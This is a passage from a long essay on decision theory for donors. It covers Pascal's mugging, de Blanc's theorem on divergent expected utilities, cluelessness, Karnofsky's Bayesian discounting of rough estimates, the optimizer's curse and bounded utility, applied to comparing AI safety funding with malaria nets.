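In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky described a stranger kind of instability. He was considering Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that treats every hypothesis as a computer program and halves its probability for each extra bit of length. He worried that anyone could get an AI built this way to hand over money by saying a single sentence.

A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if the demand is refused. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers, in which each added arrow repeats the operation before it. 3↑3 is 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and the stranger's number has one more arrow.

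The program for a world in which the stranger is telling the truth must be long, since it has to describe the outside world, the magic and the stranger's link to both. Its probability is therefore minute. But the number of victims takes very little code to write down. Adding an arrow lengthens the program by a few bits, which divides the probability by some small factor, while the number of victims grows by a vastly larger factor. The expected number of deaths therefore has no upper limit, so the AI hands over the money.

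Commenters suggested that the possibilities cancel out, because refusing to pay might just as easily save those people. This is a standard reply to Pascal's original wager, where a believer must consider rival gods. Another commenter answered that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, so the threat shifts the odds a little. With so many lives at stake, any remaining difference determines what the AI does unless the probabilities cancel exactly.

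Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the problem without simulations or threats of mass murder. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to repay Pascal a multiple of his wallet's contents tomorrow if Pascal hands over the wallet now. Pascal thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the man would pay back ten times the money. He sensibly says that a repayment of 2,000 times the money is much less likely.

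The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that he both has them and would keep any promise he made at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair trade. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 expected happy days. Pascal values each extra happy day as much as the last, so he gives up his wallet.

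The philosopher Peter Baumann replied that Pascal's credence should keep falling as the promise grows, as it did when the offer was in money. If it fell at least as fast as the promise grew, larger promises would not help the mugger. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post, objects that the magic is a single mechanism. Once Pascal allows some chance that the man can produce any amount of happiness, the size of the promise hardly matters. The objection is fair against Bostrom's Pascal, who has conceded that chance. Someone who has not conceded it can still follow Baumann's advice, unless their prior is based on program length, because such a prior cannot fall fast enough.

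### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, showed that such an agent is in trouble even if no mugger turns up. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that feeds whole numbers into an unknown environment and gets whole numbers back. The theorem needs these conditions:

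- The agent has tried only finitely many inputs, and gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results.
- Some computable rule assigns each program a positive number no larger than the probability the agent gives to that program's function. A prior that gives program number *i* a weight of 2⁻ⁱ satisfies this.
- The agent's utility depends on the output, and its absolute value is at least as large as some computable function that grows without limit.

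Under these conditions, the expected utility of any input *k* that the agent has not yet tried is a sum over all hypotheses *f*,

**Σ p(f) × U(f(k))**

and the sum does not converge. It never settles on a value, so the agent cannot say that one choice has a higher expected utility than another.

A simple lottery shows how such a sum can fail to converge. If a prize of 2ⁿ dollars has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, for every *n* from one upwards, each prize adds one dollar to the expected winnings, so the total grows without limit. De Blanc proves that infinitely many hypotheses make contributions at least this large in magnitude.

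Let B(*n*) be the largest output that any program numbered up to *n* gives for the new input, ignoring programs that never finish. No computable function can stay above B from some point on. If one did, we could add a constant to get a computable function F that is above B everywhere. By a standard theorem, some program can use its own number, *m*, to output F(*m*). But that program is among those numbered up to *m*, so B(*m*) is at least F(*m*), which contradicts F being above B everywhere.

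Next, de Blanc turns each program into a hypothesis that fits everything the agent has seen and responds to the new input with an outcome whose utility is at least as large as the program's output. This translation is computable, so the minimum probabilities of these hypotheses shrink at a computable rate. B exceeds every computable rate infinitely often, so for infinitely many hypotheses the utility is at least one divided by the probability. Each of these hypotheses raises or lowers the sum by at least 1.

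*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. De Blanc thought his most questionable assumption was that the agent's utility depends only on its own perceptions, which is like assuming that people care about their impressions of their families rather than the families themselves. An agent might also avoid the result by considering fewer hypotheses or having a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc suggested that a bounded utility function might be the simplest remedy.

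*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later dialogue, brings the mugger's argument closer to the case for Friendly AI research by having him argue from human extinction. He cites an estimate that ten quadrillion people could live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable, which is the 10¹⁶ of the running example. But the two arguments still differ, because a fixed *V* cannot make a sum diverge, however large it is, and a *p* of 10 percent is far larger than one in 10 quadrillion.

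The theorem applies once the donor adopts the general rule of always choosing the largest product. Such a donor is in the position Kruel described, always looking for a larger payoff, unless they are certain that physics sets a limit. It seems to set one, since we can apparently only ever reach a finite amount of matter, as Bostrom noted in his 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, but a donor with any doubt about the physics has to give some probability to larger payoffs. Under this rule, bed nets lose to the remotest scenarios by even more than AI safety work does, so the mugging is a reason to change the rule rather than to move money from AI to malaria.

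### Does the work help or harm?

Kruel's worry that the Institute's research could help others build AI also applies to current safety work. A method that gets a system to follow instructions reliably makes the system less likely to misbehave but also easier to sell, and the revenue can pay for more powerful systems.

Suppose the $1 million programme has a 51 percent chance of removing a millionth of the risk and a 49 percent chance of adding the same amount. With *p* at 10 percent and *V* at 8 billion, that means 800 expected lives saved or 800 lost. The net effect is

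**(0.51 × 800) − (0.49 × 800) = 16 lives**

or 2 percent of the gross effect, at $62,500 per life. If the donor revises the chance of helping from 51 to 49 percent, the programme costs 16 expected lives. To match bed nets, it needs a 62.5 percent chance of helping.

Raising *V* to 10¹⁶ doesn't make the sign any clearer. The number of lives grows from 16 to 20 million, but they are still saved under one set of odds and lost under the other. The sign does depend on the assumption that the harm would be as large as the help. If the harm would be only half as large, the programme does good on balance as long as its chance of helping is above one in three.

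Some recent experiments test a small part of this worry, whether training a model to be safer also makes it more capable. *ReSI* (2026) describes a safety-training method and its effects on four language models. Three of the models did as well as before or better on difficult science questions, and their scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning changed by between −0.90 and +2.30 percentage points. The fourth model's scores fell more on both tests. All four models became slightly worse at following instructions, by 1.31 to 2.07 points. These were single runs, so some of the small differences may be noise.

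*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a new safety-training method with older ones on one reasoning model. Two older methods lowered the model's average score on general tests by 4.87 and 7.33 points, and the new one raised it by 0.44. Safety training in these experiments therefore either reduced capability or left it about the same, which counts against the simplest version of the worry. But a developer who can make a model safe without making it less capable has one less reason to delay its release, and neither experiment measured release dates or investment.

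Another test for a connection is whether more capable models are also safer. If the two always rose together, money labelled as safety funding might be paying for capability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that scores on many safety tests closely track general capability. They called the resulting confusion "safetywashing" because a developer can present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. On one test, MACHIAVELLI, the correlation was negative.

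*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found no steady relationship between capability and safety among models from the same organisation. The correlations differed in sign and averaged −0.14 on a measure of misaligned behaviour and +0.26 on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Models of similar capability from different organisations also differed in safety. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, also concludes that capability and safety are only partly correlated, and that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general improvement would predict.

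It seems, then, that developers can make a model safer without making it more capable. This is encouraging for donors who can tell whether they are funding that kind of work. But safety research as a whole may or may not have made dangerous systems arrive sooner, since we can't tell from a correlation among finished models which of them would exist if nobody had worked on safety.

### Cluelessness

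No donor knows the probabilities nearly as precisely as the 51 and 49 percent in the example. More realistically, a donor has no reasonable basis for saying whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. Philosophers call this "cluelessness." Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes a harmless form of the problem from a serious one.

Her harmless example is helping an old lady across the road. Helping delays both people by a few seconds, which delays others, and eventually changes which children some couples conceive. One of those children, or their descendants, might become a dictator. These effects will almost certainly outweigh the direct benefit of helping, and they need not cancel out. But for every way that helping her could lead to a dictator, there is an equally plausible way that walking past could. The unforeseeable effects therefore contribute nothing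 to the difference in expected value between helping and walking past, and someone deciding whether to help can ignore them.

In serious cases, there are specific reasons on each side, but they differ in kind and there is no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves uses the example of bed nets. Saving children affects the size of the population, and there are respectable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments don't mirror each other as the dictator stories do, so a reasoner can't simply assume they cancel out. The same is true of AI safety work. A better understanding of AI systems helps people both control them and build them, and nobody has a scale for comparing the two effects.

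Orthodox Bayesians would advise someone in this position to settle on a probability by whatever means and act on it. Greaves allows that this may be right, but she also explores representing the person's beliefs by a set of probabilities. If a donor's probability that the programme helps ranges from 45 to 60 percent, its expected effect ranges from 80 lives lost to 160 saved. Greaves thinks the best account of such cases may be that there is no fact about whether the act is permissible.

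Mogensen drew a more startling conclusion from the maximality rule, which he considers plausible but does not insist on. Under this rule, an agent prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the set. He compared bed nets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a critically ill child. Nets affect population, economic growth and the environment, so they presumably raise or lower the risk of extinction. With *V* at 10¹⁶, a change in that risk of only two in a hundred trillion would matter as much as the 200 lives that $1 million of nets saves directly. If the total effect of the nets is worse than that of granting wishes on even one reasonable probability, the agent has no reason to prefer the nets.

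Mogensen doubted that work on AI risk would escape this problem. Its effects unfold over periods too long to observe, so its supporters rely on intuitive conjectures, which have a poor record where people have been able to check them. The earlier difficulty about *r* therefore applies to its sign as well as its size. Mogensen also admitted that he could not prove a rational agent's probabilities must be spread so widely, and said he was still inclined to accept effective altruists' usual priorities.

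The maximality rule has its own awkward consequence, which Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. Another pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Yet the rule permits an agent whose probabilities for the claim range widely to turn down each bet in turn.

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, rejects the sets of probabilities themselves, arguing that they are as arbitrary as the single numbers they replace. A donor who can't justify 51 percent can't easily justify a range of 45 to 60 percent either. Carr proposes that we instead be uncertain about what we ought to believe. *Should you go with your best guess?* takes the opposite side, and suggests that we may have no reason to consider most interventions good, bad or neutral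 for the far future. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) goes further and argues against Greaves's view that some cases of cluelessness are harmless.

Greaves herself gives what may be the most useful reply. Choosing a career, having a child and going to war all involve conflicting reasons with no agreed weights, and most of us use our judgement and act. Either donors should do the same, or something else explains why they feel worse about their choices. One difference is that people choosing careers can learn from the billions who have worked before them.

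Bostrom made that point about feedback when he explained why plans for the far future keep changing direction. He used "crucial consideration" to mean an idea that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts. For example, a hiker who has been carefully correcting her course might discover that the magnet in her compass has come loose, which makes all her corrections useless.

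Such considerations can reverse a conclusion repeatedly, as in Bostrom's example of whether to fund nanotechnology. We should fund it for its benefits in medicine and energy, but it could also produce terrible weapons, so we should not. If responsible people hold back, however, irresponsible ones will build it, so we should. But we are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare, so we should not. Nobody will prepare seriously until a large project begins, though, and an early project would take longer, so we should start now. Yet it would be better for superintelligent AI to come first, since it could protect us from nanotechnology, which is a reason to hold off. Bostrom saw no reason to think the sequence ended there.

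He still tentatively favoured faster progress on controlling AI, slower progress in computer hardware, and a slightly later arrival of AI. On that view, a secretary who sets up a useful mailing list for Oxford's computer scientists might be making the world slightly worse. For donors, this suggests that whether funding helps or harms depends on the project. Research that only helps people detect or restrain dangerous behaviour has a better chance of helping than research that makes every system more useful, though some doubt remains about both.

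### Beliefs that will change

Someone who expects to change their mind about AI next year, but doesn't know in which direction, can still act on their present view. Suppose a donor puts *p* at 10 percent and expects next year's evidence to raise it to 19 percent or lower it to 1 percent, with equal probability. The average is 10 percent, so today's estimate already reflects the possible changes. If the donor expected the average to be 5 percent, they should lower their estimate to 5 percent now.

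Waiting can still be worthwhile, but only if the evidence might change what the donor does. With *r* at 10⁻⁶ and *V* at 8 billion, the AI programme saves 800 expected lives at today's *p* of 10 percent, against 200 from bed nets. If the donor waits and *p* rises to 19 percent, they fund the programme and save 1,520. If *p* falls to 1 percent, the programme would save only 80, so they buy nets and save 200. The average is 860, a gain of 60 lives from waiting. If the evidence could only move *p* to 5 or 15 percent, the programme would save more lives than the nets either way, and the donor would gain nothing by waiting.

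Waiting could also make the programme less effective, because there would be less time left to use its results. If it would be 10 percent less effective next year, the average from waiting falls to 784. The donor should then act now, even though their estimate of *p* is about to nearly double or fall almost to zero.

Information about the sign is worth far more. In the 51 and 49 percent case, a donor who must choose today should buy nets and save 200 lives, since the programme would save only 16 on average. If they could first learn whether the programme helps, they would fund it 51 percent of the time and buy nets otherwise, saving an average of 506 lives. Assuming half the money does half the good, it would be worth spending up to about $600,000 of their $1 million on a study that settled the question. No real study would settle it, but one that partly answered it could still be worth funding.

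Bostrom advised avoiding hasty acts, especially irrevocable ones, and investing in finding the missing considerations. He also thought that a new argument should change our estimates by less than it first seems to, because more arguments will probably follow. Karnofsky's suggestion that donors put their money in a fund and wait follows the same logic, as long as the evidence arrives without their money. But some evidence depends on funding. If nobody pays for research on controlling AI, nobody will learn how hard it is to control, and donors who wait for that answer won't have it when they need it.

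### Where this leaves AI safety work

A donor who gives up on AI safety because its distant effects can't be assessed cannot choose bed nets on the same grounds, since their distant effects can't be assessed either. The donor needs another reason to set aside the far future, such as the view that only people alive now or soon to be alive count. Pascal's mugging is likewise a problem for every plan made by someone who maximises an unbounded total value, whether they fund work on AI or malaria. The chance that a donor will later change their mind affects when to give to any cause with a long horizon, but it doesn't show that the cause is a bad one.

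The objections specific to AI safety work are more ordinary. Estimates of its *r* have ranged over several orders of magnitude, with little evidence to narrow them, which matters a great deal if we count only the living or compare AI with other existential risks. Researchers also study the same systems they hope to make safe, so their results can reach the people building those systems and add to the risk. Cataloguing asteroids is much less likely to increase the risk of an impact. Both problems vary by project, and donors can reduce them by preferring work whose effects someone can check and whose results are of little use for making AI more powerful.

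## How much should a rough estimate be discounted?

Even a donor who chooses the project that is easiest to check has only a rough estimate of what it will achieve. Kruel distrusted such estimates but had no way to decide whether to divide them by a thousand or by five million. In August 2011, Karnofsky offered a way to set the discount in *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*. He argued that it should depend on how rough the estimate is and how far it is from what we would otherwise expect.

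### Karnofsky's adjustment

He was arguing against donors who multiply several guesses together, admit that the product could be far off, and use it anyway because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 spent on medical research would save two lives. If they take the guess literally, they should let the child drown.

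Review sites have a similar problem with products that have few reviews. BeerAdvocate treats each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores 3.97, while one with a hundred such reviews scores 4.88.

Karnofsky applied the same idea to charities, using mathematics by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Let *v* be a charity's true value and *x* someone's estimate of it. The donor starts with a prior, meaning their belief before they see the estimate. Here it is a bell curve centred on zero with variance *s*². The errors in the estimate follow another bell curve, with variance *e*². (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and about two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre.) Bayes's rule combines the two by multiplying them:

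**probability of v ∝ exp(−v²/2s²) × exp(−(x − v)²/2e²)**

The result is a third bell curve, which peaks where *v*/*s*² equals (*x* − *v*)/*e*². Solving for *v* gives

**adjusted value = x × s² / (s² + e²)**

If the estimate has no error, the donor can take it literally. If *e* equals *s*, the donor should discount the estimate by half, and if *e* is three times *s*, by 90%.

Charities may differ by large factors, so it makes sense to score them in powers of ten. A typical charity scores 0, one that does ten times as much good scores 1, and one that does a million times as much scores 6. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a charity scores 6.

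| Error spread | Adjusted score | Median, as a multiple of a typical charity | Mean, as a multiple of a typical charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1,000 | 3,800 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 16 | 130 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 4 | 43 |

A spread of 3 is plausible for a product like *p* × *r* × *V*. If the donor's guess at *p* has a spread of one power of ten, the guesses at *r* and *V* have spreads of two each, and the errors are independent, then the variances add up to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. The spread of the product is the square root of 9, which is 3.

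The last column of the table matters because an adjusted score of 0.6 is easy to misread. The score means that the charity has an even chance of being more than four times as good as a typical one. Four times is therefore the median, but someone who maximises expected value needs the mean, which a few excellent possibilities can pull far above the median. For a bell curve in powers of ten with centre *m* and variance *w*, the mean is 10 raised to the power *m* + 1.15*w*. After the adjustment, *m* is 0.6 and *w* is 0.9, so the mean is about 43 times the value of a typical charity. The same formula puts the mean at about 14 times before the donor has seen any estimate, so an estimate of a million has only tripled the expected value.

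In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Guy Srinivasan pointed out the confusion between mean and median. He redid the calculation in a spreadsheet and found that very rough estimates still had to shrink a lot. But the confusion can change the ranking. Suppose the donor also has an estimate that bed nets are 100 times as good as a typical charity, with an error spread of half a power of ten. The adjusted median for nets is 40 and the mean is 68. If the AI programme's error spread is 3 powers of ten, nets beat it on both measures. If the spread is 2, nets still have the higher median, but the programme's mean is almost twice as high.

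Karnofsky also used the formula, this time on an ordinary scale instead of powers of ten, to answer Pascal's mugging. He set *s* to 1 and assumed that a claim of size *X* is so rough that its error spread is also *X*. The adjusted value is then

**X / (X² + 1)**

which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. Larger promises count for less. A donor who allows a 99.99 percent chance that the mugger's story is worthless may feel cautious, but a sufficiently large promise will still outweigh any fixed discount. In Karnofsky's model the discount grows faster than the promise.

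This depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error spread stayed at 3, the discounted estimate would always be a tenth of the claim, and the mugger could get the money by naming a larger number. The assumption is reasonable for a stranger who can say any number he likes. It is less obvious for *V*, since Bostrom's 10¹⁶ comes from a stated population and length of time.

### Choosing the best of many guesses

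Donors have reason to discount an estimate even if it is as likely to be too low as too high. They pick the charities with the highest estimates, and those estimates are more likely than the others to be too high.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They imagined three options whose true value is zero. An analyst estimates each one separately, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so an analyst who chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85, even though none of the estimates was biased.

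The effect grows with the number of options and the size of the errors. If 30 charities are all exactly typical, and the estimates of them have an error spread of three powers of ten, there is about an even chance that at least one will look a million times as good as it is. With 100 charities, the chance is 90 percent.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the analyst's choice isn't necessarily bad, but that it is a mistake to believe the estimate attached to it. If every option has the same prior and the same error spread, the adjustment lowers all the estimates without changing their order. Unequal errors can change the order, as they did with the AI programme and bed nets. A commenter compared the problem to bidding for a contract, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost, and Gelman agreed that this "winner's curse" has a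 similar structure.

The Institute's side did not dispute this statistical point, and Muehlhauser himself explained it to LessWrong readers in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. It applies to the case for Friendly AI research because a donor who looks for the largest *p* × *r* × *V* will tend to choose the areas where people know least about *r*.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

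Doubt can also raise an estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered scientific reports that put the chance of a catastrophe at something like one in a billion. Such a figure is only right if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. Those two numbers multiply to one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the likeliest explanation would be that the report was wrong.

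Ord and colleagues collected evidence that serious errors are at least that common. One study they cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make an error in 1 to 2 percent of drug doses. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the disappointment figures in their paper on the optimizer's curse after finding a mistake in a simulation, though their general finding held.

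The paper's main example was particle accelerators, which Kruel used as an example of a danger with reassuring evidence. Before an American collider began running, physicists calculated that the chance of it turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, there would be a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere, which is far higher than the published figure. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but anyone alive to do the calculation would have seen the Earth survive, however great the danger. The corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flaw in an argument for safety makes the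 risk less certain, but the risk may be smaller than the original estimate.

The same point applies to even smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist speaking at Oxford put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that low. The remedy is to find more arguments that would have to fail separately. The physicists' safety case had three. First, any black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, which would make them easier to rule out. If they could lose it, cosmic rays should already have produced black holes that destroyed dense stars, but we can still see those stars.

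The formula can raise an estimate of *p* as well as lower it. Suppose a sceptic argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million. A donor is 90 percent sure that the argument is sound, and would put the chance at 5 percent if it isn't. The donor's own estimate should then be about 0.5 percent. Now suppose an alarmed researcher argues that the chance is 90 percent. If the donor thinks this argument is as likely to be sound as not, and would again put the chance at 5 percent if it isn't, the donor's estimate should be 47.5 percent. The adjustment roughly halves the high estimate and multiplies the low one by 5,000. With *r* at one in a million and *V* at 8 billion, raising the low estimate reduces the cost per life saved from $125 million to $25,000.

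This approach requires an estimate of the risk if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what that risk is for the Large Hadron Collider. They also consider the objection that their method would forbid us to drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is safe. They reply that without a plausible mechanism by which dropping the pencil could cause a disaster, holding on to it seems just as likely to end the world. Machines that pursue the wrong goals are at least a plausible mechanism, so an AI sceptic can't make the same reply.

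Karnofsky nevertheless objected to part of the paper. To show that their conclusion was robust, Toby Ord and colleagues had supposed a 90 percent chance that their method was wrong. Even then, the one-in-a-billion estimate rises to about one in ten million. Karnofsky thought this kind of reasoning could make an aggressive claim look conservative, as the 99.99 percent discount does with the mugger. Ord answered that a bell curve, with or without a log scale, is the wrong prior for such cases.

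They disagree about whether a claim becomes less probable as the number in it grows. For the collider, the number of lives at stake was the population of the Earth, 6.5 billion, so nobody could inflate it to overcome the discount. The same is true of the AI programme if *V* counts only people alive now. Karnofsky's objection is stronger when *V* is astronomical, because a donor can then offset any fixed doubt by assuming a longer future or a larger population.

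Ord had no objection to adjusting estimates in general. He wrote that if someone scores 150 on one IQ test, we should expect a lower score on the next. But he thought Karnofsky's post blurred the difference between maximising expected value and calculating it badly. Amodei said the point was broader. He accepted expected value as a goal but thought that people who write out the probabilities and payoffs usually mislead themselves, much as a historian would if they tried to explain the Second World War by simulating its elementary particles.

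### Where does the prior come from?

Karnofsky's formula shifts the question from the estimate to the prior, which nobody has measured either. BeerAdvocate gave no reason for choosing ten extra reviews rather than one or a hundred. Karnofsky believed the site had once used a higher number and that lowering it changed the rankings dramatically. He didn't know whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all altruistic spending, and he had no averages for any of these groups.

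The commenter David Barry worked out how much this matters. He started from a published estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for about $100, and assumed that the treatment ranks in the top 5 percent for cost-effectiveness. A typical charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95 percent of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. In the running example, with an error spread of 3, the median after discounting is four times typical if the prior has a spread of 1, but a thousand times typical if the prior also has a spread of 3.

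Karnofsky therefore preferred to use an intuitive prior, built from a lifetime of seeing what actions achieve, and to say openly that it was an intuition. He conceded that this could be an excuse for believing what one wants. A commenter named Jonah raised another weakness. The best charities may be thousands of times as good as the average, and people's intuitions often don't reflect differences of that size.

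Steven Kaas gave the fullest reply in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), which MIRI paid for. He argued that Karnofsky's examples work only because their priors almost rule out large effects. On an ordinary scale, a bell curve is about 5 × 10²¹ times as high at its centre as ten standard deviations away. Carl Shulman, whom Kaas quotes, pointed out that vaccinating people in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. A donor with a bell-curve prior would give a result more than four standard deviations above the middle one chance in tens of thousands, and so could hardly have believed the evidence for vaccines.

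Using powers of ten solves that problem, because with a standard deviation of 1, a factor of a hundred is only two standard deviations. But then only about one charity in a billion is a million times as good as typical. Shulman turned this into a "charity doomsday argument". Kaas puts the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact at about one in a million per century, and says that a search costing roughly $100 million ruled one out for the near future. If humanity has a vast future, that search was immensely valuable for its cost. But someone with this prior is almost certain that no charity is immensely valuable, so they should conclude that humanity has no vast future, which would be a strange thing to learn from statistics about charities.

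Beckstead replied in the comments that the argument fails if ordinary charities also affect the distant future. Saving children's lives may change economic growth or political stability, so asteroid searches might be less exceptional than they look. Kaas agreed that this narrows the gap, but doubted that aid would happen to be the best way to make humanity safer. He estimated that if a country of 100 million people brought space settlement forward by a month, each person would have contributed about 25 milliseconds. This estimate does little to address Beckstead's main concern, which was whether aid makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

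Kaas also considered a power law, in which very large values are more common than on a bell curve. In his example, every charity saves at least 10 lives per million dollars, one in a thousand saves at least 1,000, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. He argued that a one-in-a-million prior is easier to overcome than it sounds. Most of those million charities aren't trying to have the largest possible effect, so a donor can rule them out once it's clear what they do. We also overcome worse odds all the time. If you run into a friend in a foreign country, the prior odds against that person being your friend may be billions to one, but you soon have no doubt.

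But a face is much better evidence than an argument about *r*, and the power law helps only if the estimate is fairly precise. With the same kind of error as before, the power law subtracts a fixed number of powers of ten from an estimate, whereas the bell curve removes a fixed proportion of them. The table gives the adjusted medians when the error spread is 1. The middle column is in multiples of a typical charity, and the last is in multiples of the least effective one.

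| Estimate | Bell-curve prior in powers of ten, spread 1 | Kaas's power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | 350 |
| 10¹² | 1 million | 350 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 100 million | 3.5 trillion |

The power law shrinks the two larger estimates far less. But the amount it subtracts is proportional to *e*², so it grows from about 3.5 powers of ten to 31 when the error spread is 3. All three medians then fall to within a factor of three of the least effective charity. Assuming that a few charities are extraordinarily good therefore gives little help to a donor who is guessing at *r*.

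Kaas's case is stronger when an estimate is either right or worthless. He reports Salamon's estimate that each dollar of research on AI risk would save eight present-day lives, and he takes $1,000 as the price of saving a life through international aid. If Salamon's reasoning either works or fails completely, it needs only about one chance in 10,000 of working for the research to match aid. It is natural to treat a premise such as "machines could escape human control" as all-or-nothing. This treatment suits *r* less well, because a programme can easily turn out to be a thousandth as effective as its supporters hoped.

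Kaas also warned against applying the same scepticism twice. Suppose a researcher's raw calculation gives a charity a score of 12 on a base-10 log scale, and the researcher, whose prior has the same spread as the error, sensibly halves it to 6. A donor with the same prior should accept the 6. A donor who mistakes it for a raw figure and halves it again gets 3, undervaluing the charity by a factor of a thousand. It is often hard to tell how much a published estimate has already been discounted.

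He then asked whether past charities are a fair comparison. People's experience comes mostly from small actions with quick results, and nobody has observed the effects of their own choices for longer than a lifetime. Someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere should still allow for swans of another colour in the southern one. Karnofsky thought the more relevant record was that of projects that had looked enormously valuable in rough estimates. He wrote that there must have been many of these, and that few had worked out. Kaas answered that a few failures prove little about long shots. If five projects each had a 10 percent chance of success, all five would fail 59 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, fifty such projects would all fail only about once in 200 times, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many such projects there have been, and neither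 side had counted them.

Karnofsky agreed that his adjustment ruled out only charities that had little to rely on except the size of the stakes, not existential-risk charity in general. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that decision-makers often have to act on rough probabilities. The engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle Challenger had no large trials to cite, and launching on schedule was as much a choice as waiting. This is a good reason not to dismiss *p* merely because nobody has measured it, but a donor still needs some evidence about *r*.

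The formula can at least help the donor decide which evidence to look for. In the example with an error variance of 9, the guess about *p* contributed 1, and the guesses about *r* and *V* contributed 4 each. If researchers established *p* exactly and the estimate stayed at a million, the adjusted median would rise from 4 times typical to 4.6 times. If they established *r* exactly instead, it would rise to 10 times.

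## May a rational agent cap utilities or ignore tiny probabilities?

Karnofsky's adjustment changes what a donor believes about a charity. Some philosophers would instead change how the donor acts on those beliefs, so that a vast payoff at a tiny probability, like the one in Pascal's mugging, no longer determines the choice. They have proposed capping utility, ignoring small probabilities and giving extra weight to bad outcomes. The economist Robin Hanson preferred to adjust the beliefs, by lowering the probability of any story in which one person decides the fate of very many others.

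### A ceiling on utility

A utility function is bounded if no outcome can be worth more than some fixed amount. One simple example is

**u(n) = L × n / (n + L)**

where *n* is the number of lives saved and *L* is the ceiling. While *n* is much smaller than *L*, each life counts almost in full. When *n* is enormous, u(*n*) is almost equal to *L*. Suppose a donor sets *L* at a trillion lives and gives the mugger one chance in a quadrillion of telling the truth. The mugger's offer is then worth at most a thousandth of a life, whatever number he names.

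The ceiling hardly matters to the $1 million AI programme if we count only the 8 billion people alive now. With *p* at 10 percent and *r* at one in a million, it reduces the programme's value from 800 lives to 794. With *V* at 10¹⁶, it reduces the value from a billion lives to 100,000, which is still 500 times what the same money achieves with bed nets. But *p* must then be at least one in 5,000 for the programme to match the nets, compared with one in fifty million without the ceiling.

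The best argument for a ceiling comes from decision theory. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that the standard axioms behind expected utility require bounded utilities. One of those axioms, continuity, implies that if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, then a small enough chance of X, with Z otherwise, is worse than Y. If X is the St Petersburg game, the 2ⁿ lottery that illustrated de Blanc's theorem, with prizes measured in utility, then its expected utility is infinite, and any chance of playing it, however small, is better than any Y with finite utility. A ceiling avoids this violation of continuity by ruling out such games.

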